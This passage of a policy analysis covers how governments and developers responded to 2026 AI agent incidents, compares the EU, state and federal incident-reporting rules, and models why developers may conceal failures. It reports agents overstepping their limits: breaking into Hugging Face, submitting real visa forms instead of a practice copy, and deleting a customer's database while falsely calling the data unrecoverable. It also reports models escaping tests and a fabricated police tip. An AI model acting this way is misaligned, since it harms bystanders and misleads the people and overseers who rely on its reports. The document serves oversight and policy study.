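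Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force when the companies signed it. It had not done so by early December. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their boards' independent committees "will aim to" review compliance by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to see whether a company has broken its promise, but no official can punish it for doing so.

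Trump named four officials on 4 October to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its name follows a presidential order that told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the group has no statutory authority.

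A few days later, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But it announced no penalties or way of checking compliance, according to a report relayed in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

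The group held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It commissioned a study of AI risks and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. On 17 October, Clayton told a television interviewer that the government should be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

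By 12 November, task force officials had urged agencies at a White House meeting to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to make companies more willing to report serious ones. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying Bloomberg, described this as a move away from earlier threats to punish developers of unsafe products.

The change resembles the protection that American pilots get when they report mistakes to NASA. That protection is a sensible way to get honest reports, but pilots must send a report to qualify, and it is unclear whether AI companies would have to. Without that condition, a liability limit would also protect companies that stay silent. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

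### Existing powers

Agencies that already had legal powers could do more than the task force. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. If so, the breach didn't start the investigation, though it may have intensified it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, which has recommended leniency.

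The Justice Department formed a separate task force on 5 November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. On 3 December, it announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) stresses that the guidance isn't a new criminal law. The guidance could affect many more companies than the bills in Congress, because it applies to ordinary businesses that use agents.

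The strongest federal action in this period may have been unrelated to the breach. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. Lieu was promoting a bill that would give the government clearer power to do this, so his office had a reason to make the episode sound clumsy. But the shutdown went further than anything the task force has done, and officials acted because of what the models could do, before any disaster.

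California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, took effect in January 2026. After the breach, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to create a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems and a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November, he published experts' recommendations for mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests. It is less clear that the breach led Newsom to sign the bills, because California had been passing AI laws for years.

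### Was the breach a focusing event?

The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than the Replit deletion did. It was sudden for everyone outside the companies. In July, it was also unlike anything the public had heard of, although it became less exceptional as developers disclosed more incidents. It did little direct harm, but it showed that agents could attack a company that had no part in the test, which meets the definition's clause about possible future harm. Only one company was harmed, but many developers rely on its platform, so there was a recognisable community with an interest in what had happened.

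The clearest difference is in who learned of each event and when. No policymaker is on record as having noticed the Replit deletion. Two members of the House cited the breach only two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* mentions that OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, who may have known before the public did. American legislators seem to have found out at about the same time as everyone else.

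The breach was still an unusual focusing event because it drew more attention from officials than from the public. Most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of it. Under Birkland's two-year limit, a final judgment isn't possible until July 2028.

### Why everyday mishaps got no such response

The Replit deletion and the Hugging Face breach did similar amounts of direct damage. Replit's customer lost more than 2,000 records but later recovered them, and intruders got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets. The amount of damage therefore can't explain why only one of the incidents led to a congressional hearing.

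Whether the victim chose to use the agent probably matters more. Lemkin had chosen Replit's agent and could switch to another supplier if unhappy. Hugging Face was a bystander, and nothing it could have done as a customer would have protected it. Harm to bystanders is a standard reason for governments to regulate, and very few everyday agent mishaps cause it.

Organised groups also made a difference. Five advocacy groups endorsed Lieu and Moran's bill when it was introduced: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. They already wanted stricter control of powerful AI, and the breach gave them a vivid example to support their case. Victims of everyday mishaps have no comparable groups lobbying for them.

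The October demand for disclosure complicates this comparison. Twenty incomplete visa forms were an everyday mishap in scale, but officials responded within days. The forms did no damage, since the department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised. The form belonged to the federal government, which helps to explain the reaction. The mishap also came after the breach, when officials were already worried about agents that crossed boundaries. In the simple model of fading attention, small mishaps keep interest high until a serious failure occurs, but here the serious failure came first and seems to have drawn more attention to a small one.

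Not every small failure seems to have that effect. The two July reports of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' data involved the same developer as the breach and came while Congress was paying attention, but no official is known to have reacted to either. Officials apparently saw the visa forms as part of the same problem as the breach, and the deletions as a matter between a company and its customers. If so, fewer deletions would do little to reduce the pressure for rules about rogue agents.

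### Other explanations

Besides the breach, the most convincing explanation for why governments acted is that developers disclosed several incidents within a few weeks. In mid-September, Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI had revealed six more incidents. According to the Bloomberg report that Shorouk News relayed, Trump created his task force after a series of breaches had raised public concern about catastrophic risks to a level the administration could no longer ignore.

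The dates support this explanation for the White House but not for Congress. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, while the accord came ten weeks after it. The White House would probably have acted sooner if the July breach alone had been enough. On 1 September, American officials were still urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI. So small signals may have accumulated, as O'Donovan's argument about repeated events would predict. But these signals were of the same alarming kind, so they aren't evidence that incidents like deleted folders accumulate in the same way.

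The AI companies' own warnings are another possible cause. Several executives had warned that their technology could threaten humanity and called for regulation. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later published a second part on what legislation should include, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

These warnings may have influenced the accord, which AI companies signed and which contains the kind of commitments they find acceptable, but the warnings don't explain the bills well. The Kill Switch Act came before Amodei's September essay, and Hawley has attacked the companies' proposals, saying at the hearing, "No to them writing the regulations." Warnings had also been common for years without leading to much federal action. The breach may have made them believable, as it seems to have done for conservatives in the Engagious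 groups, in which case the effects of the breach and the warnings can't be separated.

The midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians another reason to act. The accord came five weeks before the vote, and at the same event Trump promised that technology companies would contribute to the communities around their data centres. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Wiblin estimates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash against the governing party.

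The election explains the timing of the accord better than that of the Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced more than three months before the vote. It might also explain why the task force threatened developers in October and recommended leniency nine days after the election. But officials may have learned from the companies that fear of lawsuits was discouraging reports. The task force also kept working after the vote and agreed on the accord's first deadlines a month later.

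It is impossible to say how much each cause contributed, but the breach probably gave legislators their main example, and the later disclosures and the approaching election probably moved the White House to act. No one appears to have cited an everyday mishap as a reason for any of these measures.

### How much became law

The case counts against the claim that governments notice AI failures only after a catastrophe. Nobody died, but the event led to bipartisan bills, a Senate hearing and a reversal in what the White House asked of developers. In February, the White House had opposed a state law that required incident reports within 15 days, but in October its own task force demanded immediate reports.

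The claim is better supported if the test is new law. The October demand was stricter than Utah's bill but had no enforcement behind it, while the bill would have created a legal duty. Jones and Baumgartner's theory of friction would predict this pattern, in which an alarming breach was enough to prompt easy steps, such as introducing a bill in Congress, but not the harder step of passing one.

It is too early to conclude that the breach was too mild to produce a federal AI law. Only five months have passed, and Congress has been slow to act even after the far deadlier Potomac collision.

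The Kill Switch Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu has said that Congress could pass it by then, but at the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted. Even if all the Democrats agreed, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting to Congress and kill switches might attract majorities that large, but stricter rules probably wouldn't at the current level of concern.

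The breach may have more lasting effects through institutions than through these bills. In November, House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. It plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. It has no legal powers, but its members will have a reason to pay attention to the next rogue agent even if the public has lost interest. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, will be able to influence which bills get a vote.

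## Incident-reporting laws: when they passed and which failures they catch

By early December 2026, the European Union and three American states had created new incident-reporting duties for AI developers, but Congress had not. All four acted before anyone knew of the Hugging Face breach, and none was responding to an AI disaster. The state laws set their reporting thresholds so high that developers would not have to report most of the agent failures described so far.

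### Laws that passed without a disaster

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law, and the EU adopted it in 2024. ChatGPT's release during the negotiations led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and agents run on. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with those rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

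California began with a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #63* calls the resulting bill, SB 53, a "weaker sequel". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cite the experts' report and testimony at hearings, but no incident. They list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible results of advanced AI. They also note that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so part of the law makes existing practice compulsory. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis written for legislators.

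New York's legislature had approved its own bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it unless she could replace the whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of California's wording and kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). She cited California's example and the federal government's failure to act as her reasons, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

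Illinois copied both states. Its bill had passed both chambers by the end of May 2026 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*).

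The October 2026 guidance on rogue agents came three months after the breach. But a 2025 White House plan had already called for work on AI incidents, and NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May. The breach probably affected the content and timing of the guidance more than the decision to write it.

| Rule | Date | Event its sponsors cited | What else moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | No single event | An existing approach to product safety; ChatGPT's release widened it |
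| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | No single event | The AI Act called for it |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | None | A vetoed bill, an expert report and three advocacy groups |
| New York, RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026 | None in the governor's stated reasons | California's law and federal inaction |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | None in the Act | The California and New York laws |
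| Guidance from NIST and two security agencies | 16 October 2026 | None known, though it followed the breach | A 2025 White House plan and a May workshop |

These laws refute the strict claim that governments act only after a disaster. They also weaken the claim that everyday mishaps create pressure for regulation, since no sponsor appears to have relied on a deleted database or a wrong purchase to make the case. In Kingdon's terms, advocates had a solution ready and the politics became favourable without a focusing event.

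The evidence better supports the weaker claim, that governments do little without a disaster. California's governor, Newsom, rejected the stricter bill and accepted the lighter one, and New York's governor pushed her state towards the lighter text. Newsom published recommendations for mandatory testing and emergency shutdowns only after the breach. Governments may be able to pass reporting duties without a disaster, but not rules that restrict what developers can build.

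### What developers must report

The three state laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their definitions of a "critical safety incident" are nearly identical. The developer of such a model must report any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
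- A "catastrophic risk" materialises. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The model escapes control and a person dies or is injured.
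- The model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The thresholds are uneven. A developer would have to report losing control of a model if one person broke a wrist, but not an unsupervised agent's cyberattack that destroyed $900 million worth of property, as long as nobody was hurt and the agent hadn't deceived its developer. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage.

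The damage threshold in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is $1 billion, though even a specialist outlet, Capitol News Illinois, reported it as $1 million when the governor signed the law. A $1 million threshold might have caught some ordinary agent failures.

Of the four clauses, only the deception clause requires no injury or damage. It is the closest these laws come to covering near misses, but it covers only one kind.

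European law sets a lower threshold for harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition gives no figure for property damage, and DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised its vague terms.

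But Article 73 of the Act places this duty only on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring staff or running a power grid. Most coding agents and office assistants are not in that category. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so providers may have to report very few incidents before then.

The code of practice matters more for agents because it applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Its reporting commitment covers similar harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The Act requires the developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets deadlines for doing so.

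| Rule | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Are reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No duty to publish |
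| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General | No; anonymised annual summary from 2029 |
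| Federal guidance | Control incident or near miss | None, since reports are voluntary | NIST and the National Security Agency | Developers should share details where appropriate |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. Illinois delays many of its law's other requirements until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

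Every frontier developer must report, but under the state laws only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A company as large as OpenAI could easily pay such a fine, although Cruise's experience suggests that losing regulators' trust can cost much more.

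### Control incidents and control near misses

The October guidance uses much broader definitions. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its terms begin with "SI", for "super intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the two main definitions.

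An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards must be intended to limit the agent's task or keep humans in charge, and they can be explicit, like a written order, or implicit.

The definition does not require harm, and Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. Control incidents differ from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, because the AI system itself causes the problem.

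The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed. The Morse code attack on a trading bot would not be a control incident. The distinction helps engineers because attackers and agents that go wrong unprompted require different defences. But the definition excludes a large class of agent failures that look the same to the people who lose money.

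A "control near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent in a test might find a password for a live system and start to log in before a monitor shuts it down. The guidance asks developers to share both control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency after meeting any legal duties.

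TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises NIST's guidance for addressing only organisations that run agents. Between July and October, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or testing. By the executive's count, about half affected an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga sells services to potential victims, which gives him a reason to emphasise the gap. NIST recommends that developers notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but its guidance gives victims little help in detecting the problem themselves.

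National Law Review expects the voluntary guidance to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and its definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That is plausible, since courts often use recognised standards to decide whether someone was careless. It would give the guidance some force, but only after something went wrong and someone sued.

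### Three failures under each set of rules

Three past failures of increasing severity show what the rules catch. An agent deleted a customer's database, an agent filed a real government form by mistake, and a group of agents broke into another company.

The Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The agent's output falsely described the data as unrecoverable, but that misled a customer, and the state laws' deception clause covers only deception against the model's developer. The state laws also require reports only from companies that train frontier models, so a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model has no duty to report under them, even if its product's design caused the failure.

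Under the EU code, the permanent loss of a company's records might count as serious harm to property, but a loss that the customer reverses the next day almost certainly wouldn't. Under the federal guidance, the deletion fits the definition of a control incident, because Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and the agent broke it. But the guidance is aimed mainly at training and testing, and it might not apply to products that customers already use.

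In the wrong-form case, a model in Anthropic's tests was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The applications did no harm, so no law in the table required a report, but Anthropic reported the episode to the government anyway. Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident.

The Hugging Face breach is the hardest case. The agents carried out a cyberattack, but its known damage was far below $1 billion and it injured nobody, so only the deception clause might cover it. A regulator could argue that the clause's exception for tests doesn't apply because this test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to elicit deception against OpenAI. The pending AI Kill Switch Act has a broader exception, which excludes structured testing in general.

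The regulator would still have to show that the agents had used deception against OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over both points, and escaping through a technical flaw may not count as deception. Only California's law was in force at the time.

The EU code is clearer. Its cybersecurity category describes events like a cyberattack on another company, and the reporting deadline is five days if the breach is serious. GovAI mentions that OpenAI notified EU authorities. It is less certain whether the European rules fully cover unreleased models.

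| Rule | Agent deletes a customer's database | Agent files a real government form by mistake | Agents break into another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, for an ordinary coding agent | No | No, unless the agent belongs to a high-risk system and does serious harm |
| EU code of practice | Probably not, unless the loss is serious and permanent | No | Yes, if the breach is serious |
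| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Arguable, and only under the deception clause |
| Federal guidance | Fits the definition; reporting is voluntary | Fits the definition; reporting is voluntary | Fits the definition; reporting is voluntary |

The rules with the widest definitions are voluntary, and the binding ones cover very few failures. American legislators acted before a disaster, but their rules mostly require a report only after one. Of the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed between July and October, none appears to have injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. California's law would therefore have required a report only if a developer found that its model had used a kind of deception that the law covers.

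Officials also can't tell from reports filed under these laws whether everyday mishaps are becoming rarer, because the laws don't require a report until an event comes close to a catastrophe. Agents might delete 10,000 customer databases one year and 100 the next, and a state office could receive no reports in either year.

The state laws also give officials information besides incident reports. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and, in all three states, send the government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are due whether or not anything has gone wrong, usually every three months.

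New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the expense among those developers. California's law has no such charge. Industry funding should make an office less vulnerable to the underfunding that Downs described, though depending on the companies it oversees could create other problems.

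### When the deadline starts

The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so neither helps if the developer hasn't noticed the problem.

The recent cases suggest this is a serious limitation. According to the TechRadar article, a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. None of these delays would necessarily have broken a reporting deadline, even if the incidents had met the threshold.

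The public can partly make up for this, because all three states let anyone report a critical safety incident. The owner of a compromised system, for example, needn't wait for the developer to report it. But officials must review developers' reports and may ignore the public's, and the high threshold applies to both.

The authorities' duties after a report also differ. In Europe, a market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report under Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The American state laws require officials to review reports but don't let them order a fix. Officials can pass reports to other agencies, so a useful warning could still reach somebody with more authority, though the Potomac collision showed how easily such warnings can fail to get through.

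The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a report won't make a failure more visible to voters. The reason given in California's law is that publishing the details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unfixed security flaw secret, but a weaker one for withholding a report years later.

The annual summaries must be anonymous and aggregated. Because there are few frontier developers and the reporting threshold is high, officials may have only one or two incidents to summarise, and may struggle to describe them without revealing the company. The summaries might therefore keep legislators vaguely aware of the problem without giving the public a specific incident to react to.

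### The dispute over near misses

If serious incidents are rare and reporting laws don't cover small ones, near misses are the obvious way to give regulators more information. Researchers and developers disagree more about whether the law should require companies to report them than about whether near misses are useful.

Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm, so it covers near misses. Their case for separating learning from punishment suggests a legal duty to report serious incidents and a protected channel for reporting near misses, like the confidential one pilots have. According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

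The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has focused on voluntary information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation that covers the Forum's scheme, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning. It defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body that a qualifying event has occurred. By these definitions, most near misses would fall under voluntary information sharing.

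One clear advantage of voluntary exchange over the state laws is speed. Under those laws, a government office collects information and releases a summary once a year. A developer that discovered how its agents had escaped from a test could use an industry channel to warn its competitors the same day. A working channel of that kind might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

A legal duty to report near misses would also be hard to define. Suppose a developer's agents carry out five million tasks a day and attempt a forbidden action in one of every 10,000, and its safeguards block every attempt. If each attempt counted as a near miss, the company would have to file 500 reports a day, or about 182,500 a year. American air traffic controllers took 11 years to file roughly that many mandatory reports.

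A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for near misses. If companies must report those they find, one that monitors its agents closely will file far more reports than one that doesn't, and will look worse. Hoefer adds that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. California's and Illinois's laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests but don't give developers immunity for what they admit.

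The case against relying on voluntary sharing is that nobody outside the exchange can tell what is missing. A developer could share its harmless near misses and withhold the embarrassing ones, or leave the Forum. Regulators also couldn't reliably calculate how often near misses happen, because they wouldn't know how many companies had stayed silent.

As a compromise, the law could require an immediate report only for near misses that got past the last safeguard or reached someone else's system. For the rest, developers could send monthly totals along with the number of tasks their agents had carried out. This would spare officials thousands of trivial reports and let them calculate the rate of incidents per task. Road safety regulators already use a similar approach.

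Whether any of this needs a law depends mostly on how developers behave without one. The voluntary channel for reporting to NIST and the National Security Agency opened only in October 2026, and there appear to be no public figures on how many near misses developers have reported.

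## Disclosure: do developers hide failures when failures are rare?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 agent incidents came from the companies whose agents caused them. The public can rely on this source only while developers look for failures and disclose them. A developer that has one failure a year may have more reason to hide it than a developer that has one a week. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s by asking when managers tell investors bad news.

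### When silence gives a company away

Suppose everybody knows that a developer has just had an incident, but not how bad it was. The damage is equally likely to rate 1, 5 or 10. If the developer stays silent, outsiders assume the average, about 5.3. A developer whose incident rated 1 looks better if it publishes, so it does. Outsiders then know that a silent developer's incident rated 5 or 10, and they assume 7.5. This pushes a developer with a 5 to publish too, so outsiders can conclude that any developer still silent had a 10.

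In theory, investors who know that managers are holding back bad news assume the worst, so managers end up disclosing everything. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) traces this argument to work from 1980 and 1981.

The argument fails when outsiders don't know whether there is any news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers are reluctant to release information that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea and found that disclosure is only partial under this uncertainty, and that managers release more bad news when investors are more suspicious.

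Agent failures fit Dye's case well because nobody outside an AI developer knows whether a recent test run went wrong, whereas investors know that a listed company has earnings to announce.

The model implies that rarity encourages silence, and a worked illustration suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose an incident would cost a developer between 0 and 100 points of standing, with every value equally likely, and that secrets never come out. Outsiders mark down every silent developer a little, in proportion to how likely they think it is to be hiding something. A developer gains by publishing an incident only if the incident would cost it less than that markdown. If *q* is the probability that an incident has happened, the cut-off as a share of the worst possible damage is

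(1 − √(1 − *q*²)) / *q*

When *q* is 0.5, developers publish incidents with losses of up to 27 points and hide the rest. When *q* is 0.02, they publish only those with losses of less than 1 point.

### Adding the risk of getting caught

Secrets do come out, and people punish a cover-up more than an honest admission. The next illustration adds both. Let *L* be the standing a developer loses once people know about an incident, *K* the extra penalty if they also learn that it concealed the incident, and *d* the chance that they find out. The developer can then compare two costs:

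- Disclosing costs *L*.
- Staying silent costs *q* × *L* if the secret holds, because outsiders treat a silent developer as an average case, and *L* + *K* if it doesn't.

Disclosing is cheaper when

*d* > *L*(1 − *q*) / (*L*(1 − *q*) + *K*)

The right-hand side is a bar that the chance of discovery must clear. A higher bar means that silence pays more often.

| Size of *L* | Bar when incidents are common (*q* = 0.5) | Bar when incidents are rare (*q* = 0.02) |
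|---|---|---|
| A quarter of *K* | 11% | 20% |
| Half of *K* | 20% | 33% |
| Equal to *K* | 33% | 49% |
| Twice *K* | 50% | 66% |

Rarity raises the threshold for disclosure in every row, so it gives developers more reason to stay silent unless discovery becomes more likely or the penalty for concealment rises. But the penalty matters at least as much as rarity. A developer with rare incidents and a heavy penalty for concealment (the first row) has more reason to disclose than one with common incidents and a penalty equal to *L*.

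The effect of rarity also depends on how outsiders interpret silence. If they trusted developers to report everything, silence would carry no penalty, and the bar would be *L* / (*L* + *K*) however common incidents were. That is 50% when *L* equals *K*, almost the same as the figure for rare incidents, because outsiders already trust a developer with a very good record nearly that much.

The formula covers one incident at a time, so it understates the difference. If each hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out, a developer that hides ten has a 65% chance that at least one will, compared with 10% for a developer that hides only one.

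### Does a good record make failure more expensive?

The table also covers cases where *L* changes as incidents become rarer. If a good record halves the damage from an admission, the bar is 33%, the same as when incidents were common. If a good record doubles the damage, the bar is 66%.

Car recalls offer some evidence on this. In *The liability of good reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) tested whether a good reputation worsens the market's reaction to defects, because customers expect more, or protects the company. They concluded that reputation could be a liability, as recalls hurt better-regarded carmakers more.

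Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses recalls and share prices to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. In its model, a company's value falls after a recall and then rises steadily until the next defect, so a company that has gone longer without a defect has more to lose. The paper suggests taxing each recall and paying companies a steady subsidy, which would encourage them to build safer products. A similar tax on agent failures could instead encourage developers to hide them, because an agent's mistake is easier to hide than a car's faulty brakes.

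Both studies suggest that *L* rises as failures become rarer, which supports the worry about disclosure. However, they measure what happens after a company announces a recall, not whether companies choose to announce one. Car buyers can also compare brands on reliability, but nobody yet publishes comparable figures for agents, so a developer may find it hard to build the kind of reputation that a single failure could damage.

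### Companies that hid cyberattacks

Amir and colleagues looked directly for concealment in 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them or at the same time. They knew about another 47 for at least two days without disclosing them, and outsiders then exposed those attacks. Companies treated the other 86 as immaterial.

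| | Company disclosed the attack | Outsider exposed an attack the company had withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 143 | 47 |
| Average fall in share value over three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average fall in share value over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

Amir and colleagues interpret the larger falls as evidence that companies hide their worst attacks and disclose the mild ones. Part of the difference could be punishment for the secrecy itself, but they found the same pattern in the companies' own damage estimates and in a severity index based on the type and number of records stolen.

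They used Dye's model to estimate how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers disclose it. In the model, the largest loss that managers will disclose equals the probability investors assign to an attack multiplied by the average withheld loss. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that limit, the limit is twice their average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the average withheld loss of 3.56% gives about 40%, so managers seem to disclose once investors think there is a 40% chance that an attack has happened. The real figure would be higher if investors also punished companies for secrecy.

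This is the best available evidence that companies behave as the theory predicts, and it is discouraging. When serious agent failures become rare, outsiders' suspicion will probably be well below 40%. However, the study can't include attacks that nobody ever exposed. The companies in it were also victims of hackers, whereas a developer whose agents did the hacking has more to answer for, and the victim may notice the attack.

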